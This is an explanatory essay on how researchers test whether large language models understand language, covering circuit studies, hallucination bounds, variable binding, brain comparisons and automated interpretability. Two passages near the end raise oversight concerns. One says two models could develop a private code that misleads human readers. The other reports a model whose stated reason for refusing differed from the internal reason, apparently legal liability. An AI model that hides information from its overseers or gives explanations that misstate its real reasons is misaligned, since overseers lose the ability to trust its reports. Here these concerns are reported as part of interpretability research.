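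The proofs do not show that predicting text is enough by itself, because developers also train current models by reinforcement learning, as DeepSeek did with R1. Mahowald and colleagues had suggested that functional competence might need more than prediction. A correct proof also does not show whether the model reached it as a person would. Mathematics is unusual because a computer can check the answer, so success there is weak evidence that a model can judge whether a remark will hurt someone.

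Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, is impatient with sceptics who name a test, see AI pass it and then name another. His impatience is fair towards anyone who predicted that machines would never prove such theorems. It has less force against researchers who doubt that LLMs reason as people do, because their claim was always about how the models work.

### Whether models separate language from reasoning

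LLMs might handle formal and functional language tasks with the same mechanisms, or they might divide them as the brain does. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) looked for this division in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. They used five formal tasks, such as verb agreement and the plurals of invented words, and five functional ones, such as tracking which box holds the apple. For each task they looked for a circuit, a small set of connections that preserves at least 85% of the model's performance when the researchers disrupt the rest.

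They first measured overlap, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number in either. The median was 0.15 between two formal tasks and 0.11 between a formal and a functional one, so these models had nothing like a single language network. The researchers then ran each task on the other tasks' circuits. Circuits recovered a median of 11% of normal performance from one formal task to another and 14% from one functional task to another, but only 1% to 5% between formal and functional tasks. In the version published in *Computational Linguistics* (2026), they conclude that formal tasks share some mechanisms, even if not every task needs all of them. The pattern suggests this, but a circuit that recovers only 11% of normal performance on another task can hardly do that task.

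Han and colleagues found a much sharper division in their larger models. They used 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they estimated how much each neuron (a single unit in the network) contributed to the right answer and kept the top 0.1%. These sets overlapped by 12.9% on average for tasks in the same domain and by 3.0% for tasks in different domains. When they disrupted one task's neurons, accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points on other tasks in the same domain and by 2.5 points on tasks in other domains. Disrupting the neurons for language tasks barely affected reasoning.

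The older GPT-2, which could not do the reasoning tasks, separated language from everything else but did not separate the kinds of reasoning. This suggests that the finer divisions come with ability, and may partly explain why Hanna and colleagues found less separation in smaller models. Han and colleagues' choice of tasks may also have contributed to their result, because some are close variants, such as the same kind of sum in digits and in words, which should raise the overlap within a domain. Hanna and colleagues saw this with two nearly identical tasks about capital cities, whose circuits had an overlap of 0.43. Han and colleagues also concede that many of their tasks have not been tested in a brain scanner, so the match with human brain networks is partly an assumption.

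A model with separate mechanisms for grammar and reasoning is more than an artificial language network. This counts against the idea that LLMs have only the form of language, but it does not show that they reason well.

### What it takes to understand a sentence

*What Does It Mean to Understand Language?* by Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2026) distinguishes shallow from deep understanding. One of its examples is "More people have been to Russia than I have", which sounds fine until one tries to work out what it means. In shallow understanding, the brain's language network recognises the words, works out how they fit together and forms a rough meaning from the way people use them. In deep understanding, the language network also sends information to other brain areas, which build a model of the people, objects and places described. The paper calls this transfer "exportation".

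The language network responds as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a sensible sentence about walking a dog, which is one reason to think it is shallow. The best evidence for exportation concerns theory of mind. An area towards the back of the right hemisphere responds both when people read about what a character believes and when they watch silent films that require the same kind of inference. The evidence for many other areas is still limited. There is also no agreed test of how deeply someone has understood a sentence, which makes the hypothesis difficult to refute.

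On this account, GPT-2 understands language only shallowly, while larger models may understand it more deeply. Whether an LLM understands a sentence depends on whether it builds and uses a model of the situation the sentence describes, and the answer can differ between models and subjects. This question is more useful than whether LLMs understand in general, though it leaves aside whether some meanings require a body or senses. Casto and colleagues see no consensus on that.

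Suhr's question at the workshop, "Do LLMs Use Language?", is a separate one, since a system could represent a situation well without informing or asking anyone about it. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) illustrates the difference with a sentence saying that one Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is working well, but a system that makes up the whole sentence and presents it as fact is misinforming its reader. Pre-training rewards only the kind of prediction the keyboard does.

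### Why fluent models state falsehoods

Vempala, who spoke on hallucination and understanding on the last day, has worked out with Adam Kalai of OpenAI what this difference implies. Their argument concerns base models, which have had pre-training only, and facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays:

1. Suppose that every statement in the training text is true.
2. Some facts appear in it exactly once. By a method that goes back to Alan Turing, the share of such one-off facts estimates how often the next fact from the same source would be new.
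3. A good predictor is calibrated, which means that its probabilities match real frequencies. It must therefore give about that much probability to statements it has never seen.
4. It cannot tell which unseen statements are true. For each person there are 364 wrong birthdays and one right one, so nearly all of this probability goes to falsehoods.

If 20% of birthday facts appear once, a base model should therefore get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the result to questions and to models that can answer "I don't know". With at least 99% probability,

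error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*m* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

where *s* is the share of one-off facts, *m* the number of possible wrong answers, *N* the number of training examples and *δ* the model's miscalibration. With *s* = 0.20, *m* = 364, a billion examples and perfect calibration, the minimum is about 19%. The bound depends on its assumptions. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one of Kalai and Vempala's original versions becomes empty when the training set is too large relative to the number of possible unseen statements.

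The 2025 paper also covers errors about things that do follow a pattern. It turns the model into a classifier that has to sort a half-and-half mixture of valid statements and random errors. If there are |*V*| valid statements and |*E*| possible errors, the classifier accepts any statement to which the model gives a probability above 1/|*E*|. Then:

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

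The proof covers the classifier's two kinds of mistake. If it wrongly accepts a tenth of the errors, each of those has a probability above 1/|*E*|, so the model generates them more than a tenth of the time in total. If it wrongly rejects some valid statements, a calibrated model gives all the rejected statements together as much probability as they have in real text. The valid ones among them can account for at most |*V*|/|*E*| of that probability, so the rest goes to errors. The factor of two arises because each kind of mistake comes from half of the mixture.

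A model that cannot recognise a valid answer will also generate invalid ones. In ten separate trials, DeepSeek's V3 model answered "two" or "three" when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". R1, which spelled the word out first, correctly counted one.

Kalai and Vempala would expect even a superintelligent model to hallucinate if its only goal were accurate prediction, so hallucination is poor evidence that a model understands nothing. Hallucination is not inevitable, however. A program that answered questions using a database and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate, though it would predict ordinary text very badly.

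Post-training could move models in that direction, and Kalai and colleagues think the usual tests discourage it. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know", so guessing could only raise a model's score. They propose stating a confidence threshold in each question. With a threshold of 90%, a right answer would earn 1 point, a wrong one would lose 9, and "I don't know" would score 0. For a model that was 80% sure, the expected score from guessing would be 0.8 − 9 × 0.2 = −1.

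## What researchers find inside the models

### Rules and networks

Piantadosi's talk took its title from the dispute between rules and neurons. For example, English speakers who meet a new verb, "to blick", know that its past tense is "blicked". They may be following a rule that adds "-ed" to any verb, or experience with thousands of verbs may have adjusted the connections in a network of simple units so that it produces "blicked" without containing any rule. *Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* (2017) raises the same question about the regularities of language in general.

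A rule for "any verb" needs a variable, a slot that can hold "walk", "jump" or "blick". Linking the slot to its current contents is called variable binding, and defenders of rules have long doubted that neural networks could do it systematically. Some also argued that a network that succeeded would merely be a symbolic system built out of neurons. *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (Wu, Geiger and Millière, 2025) traces this fallback argument to the psychologist Gary Marcus. Piantadosi has worked on how neurons might implement a symbolic system. The abstract of another of his talks, for *LLMs and the Study of Language, Mind, and Society*, gives the example of a stack, a list from which the last item added is the first removed. Grammars commonly use stacks to keep track of phrases inside phrases.

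Lake, Jagadish and Jiang (2026), in *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models*, combine the two approaches. Their title is almost the same as that of Lake's talk eighteen months earlier. One of their four tasks is the number game, in which a hidden program produces numbers from 1 to 100. People see a few of the numbers and judge which others the program would produce. A Bayesian model of the game gives each possible rule *h* a weight:

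*P*(*h* | numbers seen) ∝ *P*(*h*) × (1/|*h*|)ⁿ

Here *P*(*h*) is the rule's plausibility before any numbers appear, |*h*| is how many numbers it allows, and *n* is how many numbers have appeared. A rule that excludes any number that has appeared gets no weight. Suppose the program has produced 66 and 78. "Multiples of 6" allows 16 numbers and "even numbers" allows 50, so the data are (50/16)², or about ten, times as likely under the first rule. The Bayesian model gives "multiples of 6" a probability of 0.53 and "even numbers" 0.05. People largely miss the multiples of 6 or find them less compelling.

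To capture such departures, Lake and his co-authors trained a transformer with 30 million parameters on 100,000 artificial rounds of the game, until it copied the Bayesian model almost perfectly. They then trained it further on human answers for 178 sets of numbers. On 51 new sets, this hybrid's predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with people's answers, compared with 0.66 for the Bayesian model and 0.54 for a network trained only on the human answers. After 66 and 78, the hybrid's answers corresponded to a weight of 0.46 on "even numbers". It also predicted people best in the other three tasks, though not perfectly. In a task with invented words, it made one common human error too often and another too rarely.

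Most of the improvement in the number game seems to come from fitting human answers rather than from using a neural network. Lake and colleagues also fitted a Bayesian model with more than 500,000 adjustable numbers to the same answers, and it achieved about four fifths of the hybrid's gain. A model that flexible keeps little of the original theory, so its gain gives little support to a rule-based account either. The hybrid's results also can't show whether a network can discover rules by itself, because the Bayesian model supplied them in the first stage of training.

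### How a network learned to look up a variable

The study by Wu, Geiger and Millière bears directly on that question, which was also the subject of Millière's talk. They trained a transformer from scratch on short programs. Each program had sixteen lines that assigned a digit or another variable to a letter, and a last line with the letter whose value the network had to give. For example, if a program contains b = 8, q = b and z = q, and the last line has z, the answer is 8. To find it, the network has to follow three steps and ignore the irrelevant lines. The chains of assignments had one to four steps.

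The network had 37.8 million parameters in 12 layers. The researchers generated 500,000 programs, used 450,000 for training and kept 49,000 for the final test. Learning went through three phases:

1. At first the network learned only that the answer is a digit. Its accuracy was about 12%, close to chance.
2. Accuracy then jumped to 56%. The network had picked up two shortcuts, which were to answer with the digit on the first line or the digit on the second. These often worked because the program generator tended to put the starting values of long chains near the top.
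3. Much later, accuracy jumped again and eventually passed 99.9%, wherever the answer was and however long the chain.

The researchers used causal interventions to find out how the network gets its answers, since high accuracy alone doesn't show this. They ran the network on the original program and on a copy with the 8 changed to another digit, say 3. They then copied the internal state at one position and layer from the second run into the first. If the answer changed from 8 to 3, that state must have been carrying the value.

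When the answer was not near the top of the program, the value usually moved along the chain. In the example, it starts at the "8" in b = 8. Around layers 6 and 7, attention copies it to the "b" in q = b, and about a layer later to the "q" in z = q. By layer 10 it has reached the "z" in the question, and layer 11 moves it to the final colon, where the network gives its answer. The states at these steps hold variable names and digits in separate sets of components. Swapping only the digit components changed the output as predicted in 92% of cases, and swapping only the name components did so in 87%. The name therefore works like an address where the network can find a value.

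The first-line shortcut persisted throughout training, while the second-line shortcut faded. When the answer was on the first line, the network still usually sent the digit straight to the final colon in the first layer, and changing the state there altered the answer more than 80% of the time throughout training. Wu and colleagues conclude that the general mechanism developed on top of the earlier shortcuts and overrides them only when necessary. This goes against a common account of such sudden improvements, in which a network discards its shortcuts once it finds a systematic solution. A network can therefore answer almost every question correctly without using the general rule on all of them.

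The experiment refutes the claim that a neural network needs built-in variables to learn variable binding. It does not refute the fallback position that such a network has simply become a symbolic system, though "simply" understates what training did. The explanation is incomplete because, in four-step chains, the researchers could trace the value only through the second step, even though the network answered correctly.

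A small network trained on one artificial task cannot show that LLMs or people bind variables in this way. Its shortcuts reflect a quirk of the program generator, and ordinary text would encourage different ones. Researchers have separately found evidence of binding in ordinary language models. Wu and his co-authors cite work by Feng and Steinhardt, who found vectors that tag a thing and its attribute as belonging together. The vectors appeared in every sufficiently large model of the Pythia and LLaMA families.

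### Comparing models with the brain

Researchers cannot swap states between two brains, so comparisons of models with brains mostly rely on prediction. They give a model the same sentences that people hear in a scanner and record the model's internal state for each one. They then fit an equation for each voxel, a small cube of brain tissue:

predicted response = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

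The *x*s are the numbers in the model's state and the *w*s are weights chosen to fit the recordings. Researchers test how well the equation predicts responses to sentences they left out when they fitted it. A 2018 paper by Jain and Huth is an early study of this kind. Jain's talk, "Interpreting LLMs to Interpret the Brain", points to the next step, finding out what the useful numbers represent.

Gwilliams has compared GPT-2's internal states as it processed a book with the brain activity of people listening to the same book. In an interview with Weiler in *What ChatGPT understands*, Gwilliams reports that the model predicted brain activity far better than features researchers had chosen by hand, such as parts of speech and ratings of meaning, but that the model does not explain why. Gwilliams also rejects the popular inference from such results that the brain, like the model, must be a machine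 for predicting the next word. People use language for much else, including connecting with one another.

Accurate prediction shows that the model's state contains information related to the brain's response, but not that the two systems produce or use that information in the same way. A sundial predicts a clock's reading accurately, even though the two work by different mechanisms. A model's state has thousands of numbers, so it can reflect a sentence's length, topic and difficulty at once, and any of these might explain the accurate prediction.

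In *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026) tried to find out which features of a language model's internal state help predict brain responses. Their main data came from eight people who listened to 200 sentences in a high-resolution scanner. To extract the features, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the model's state as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Many of these features are easier to interpret than the original numbers. The researchers also included surprisal as a predictor. It measures how unexpected the words of a sentence are by averaging −log *p* over them, where *p* is the probability a language model gives each word.

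The sparse features predicted brain responses about as well as the full states did, using an average of 18 features per voxel. In voxels that respond to sentences that are hard to process, surprisal alone predicted responses as well as the full state did, so the match in those voxels isn't evidence that the model and the brain share representations of meaning. The other features improved predictions for voxels sensitive to abstract or concrete meaning. A feature for descriptions of places and scenes was useful for 156 of 160 "abstract" voxels, presumably because those voxels respond less to such descriptions. But two of the features that often helped tracked only the number of word-pieces in a sentence.

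Lepori and colleagues also found that a model's most general features predicted brain activity best, which they see as a deeper correspondence between model and brain. The pattern could also arise because very specific features have few chances to be active in only 200 sentences.

Another approach is to track how closely a model matches the brain as it learns. *From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) compared models of eight sizes, at 34 points in training, with recordings of the brain's language network. The match followed the models' knowledge of linguistic rules more closely than their world knowledge and reasoning, which continued to improve later. This fits Fedorenko's view that the language network is not where people reason. But the evidence is a correlation over time, and anything else that models learn early would also rise with the match. The study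 also found that bigger models were not reliably more brain-like once the researchers controlled for the number of features.

Gwilliams's lab has also begun to use interventions, though only on models. Its researchers switch off some of a model's neurons and compare its errors with those of people who have aphasia after a stroke. To some degree, the damaged models produce grammatical sentences that don't form a coherent message, as some patients do. Similar errors could have different causes, but the comparison tests more than whether one set of numbers predicts another.

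### Using AI to describe the parts of a model

Researchers cannot inspect hundreds of thousands of neurons by hand. In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, GPT-4 wrote and scored a description of every neuron in GPT-2. The results were poor at first. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8 out of 1.

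Steinhardt, whose talk was about "scalable systems for automatically understanding LLMs", has worked on better methods at Transluce, a research lab. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which he co-authored, describes all 458,752 neurons of one type in a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters. The system collects the text excerpts that activate a neuron most strongly, and an explainer model proposes descriptions based on them. A simulator model is then given only a description and some new text, and predicts how active the neuron will be at each word-piece on a scale from 0 to 10. Each description's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. For one neuron, the description "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation" scored 0.01, while a list of word fragments containing "ab" and similar letters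 scored 0.86.

The automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average and the human ones 0.55. Producing the automatic descriptions cost about 4.6 cents per neuron, or about $21,000 for the whole model. The comparison favours the automatic descriptions because the system wrote 25 candidates for each neuron and chose among them using the same kind of score. The test text also consisted mostly of passages that strongly activate the neuron. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a model's behaviour sometimes depends on weaker activity, which their descriptions may miss.

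Three papers give reasons to doubt the score itself. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) warns that a wrong description can score well if the explainer and simulator make the same mistake. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that the procedure's setup accounts for most of the variation in scores. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) reports structural shortcuts in the evaluation data. The average of 0.61 is therefore useful for comparing methods under the same conditions, but it does not mean that researchers understand 61% of the model.

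Newer systems answer questions about a model's state as a whole. Huang, Choi, Steinhardt and colleagues (2025) trained a pair of networks to do this in *Predictive Concept Decoders*. For each word-piece, the first network reduces the model's state to 16 active concepts out of 32,768. Using only those concepts, the second network answers a question, such as whether the model is assuming the user is a woman. The first network doesn't receive the question, so it has to keep information useful for many questions.

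With enough training, the pair answered questions about users' gender and age about as well as a system that could read the full state, even though the researchers had left those topics out of the question-and-answer training. The concepts also became easier to describe, but this improvement levelled off at around 100 million word-pieces of training text. Some labels remain odd. In one example with a male user, the relevant concepts were the names "Jeff" and "Luis".

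For *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Li, Guo and colleagues, including Steinhardt, trained models on tens of thousands of explanations produced by existing methods. A model generally learned to explain its own computations better than another model could explain them, even when the other model was more capable. Neuronpedia (2026), a website for interpretability research, describes a further step called natural language autoencoders, in which one model turns an internal state into text and a second tries to reconstruct the state from the text. This checks that the text carries information about the state, but the two models could in principle develop a private code that misleads human readers.

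### Studying models as they learn

The variable-binding study shows the value of examining a model during training. The final network has both a general mechanism and a shortcut for the first line, and only the earlier versions show that the shortcut came first. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Saphra co-wrote, has a chapter on this kind of learning. It covers using timing to locate mechanisms, intervening in how they form, and trying to forecast a model's behaviour.

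The case for this approach is that a mechanism's role in the finished model can differ from its role in learning. Switching off a component after training shows whether the finished model depends on it. To find out whether the model needed the component to acquire an ability, researchers have to suppress it during training and see whether the ability still develops. That requires control of the training, or at least saved copies of the model from many stages, which outside researchers rarely have for commercial models.

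The survey's main question is whether understanding how models work makes them safer. Barez and colleagues think it might, but they are unsure whether current methods are adequate for the most serious failures that behavioural tests miss.

### Reasoning before answering

Barak's title, "AI safety via Inference-time compute", suggests that letting models do more computation before they answer is another way to make them safer. A model that reasons in writing first can compare a request with its developers' rules, notice that an instruction is ambiguous, or correct a draft. Spelling out a word before counting its letters helped DeepSeek's R1 answer accurately. But safety is harder to check than a letter count. More reasoning cannot supply a fact that the model lacks, and where the rules are vague, it may only produce a longer argument for the wrong choice.

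Developers who judge a model's safety by its written reasoning also need that reasoning to reflect what determines the answer. Huang and colleagues found a case where it might not. When the model they studied refused a harmful request, its stated reason was typically the user's safety. The explanation their system produced from the model's internal state was legal liability, and concepts related to liability were active in the model. They treat this as a lead to investigate, since a concept can be active without affecting the answer. Researchers could test whether those concepts contributed to the refusal by intervening on them.
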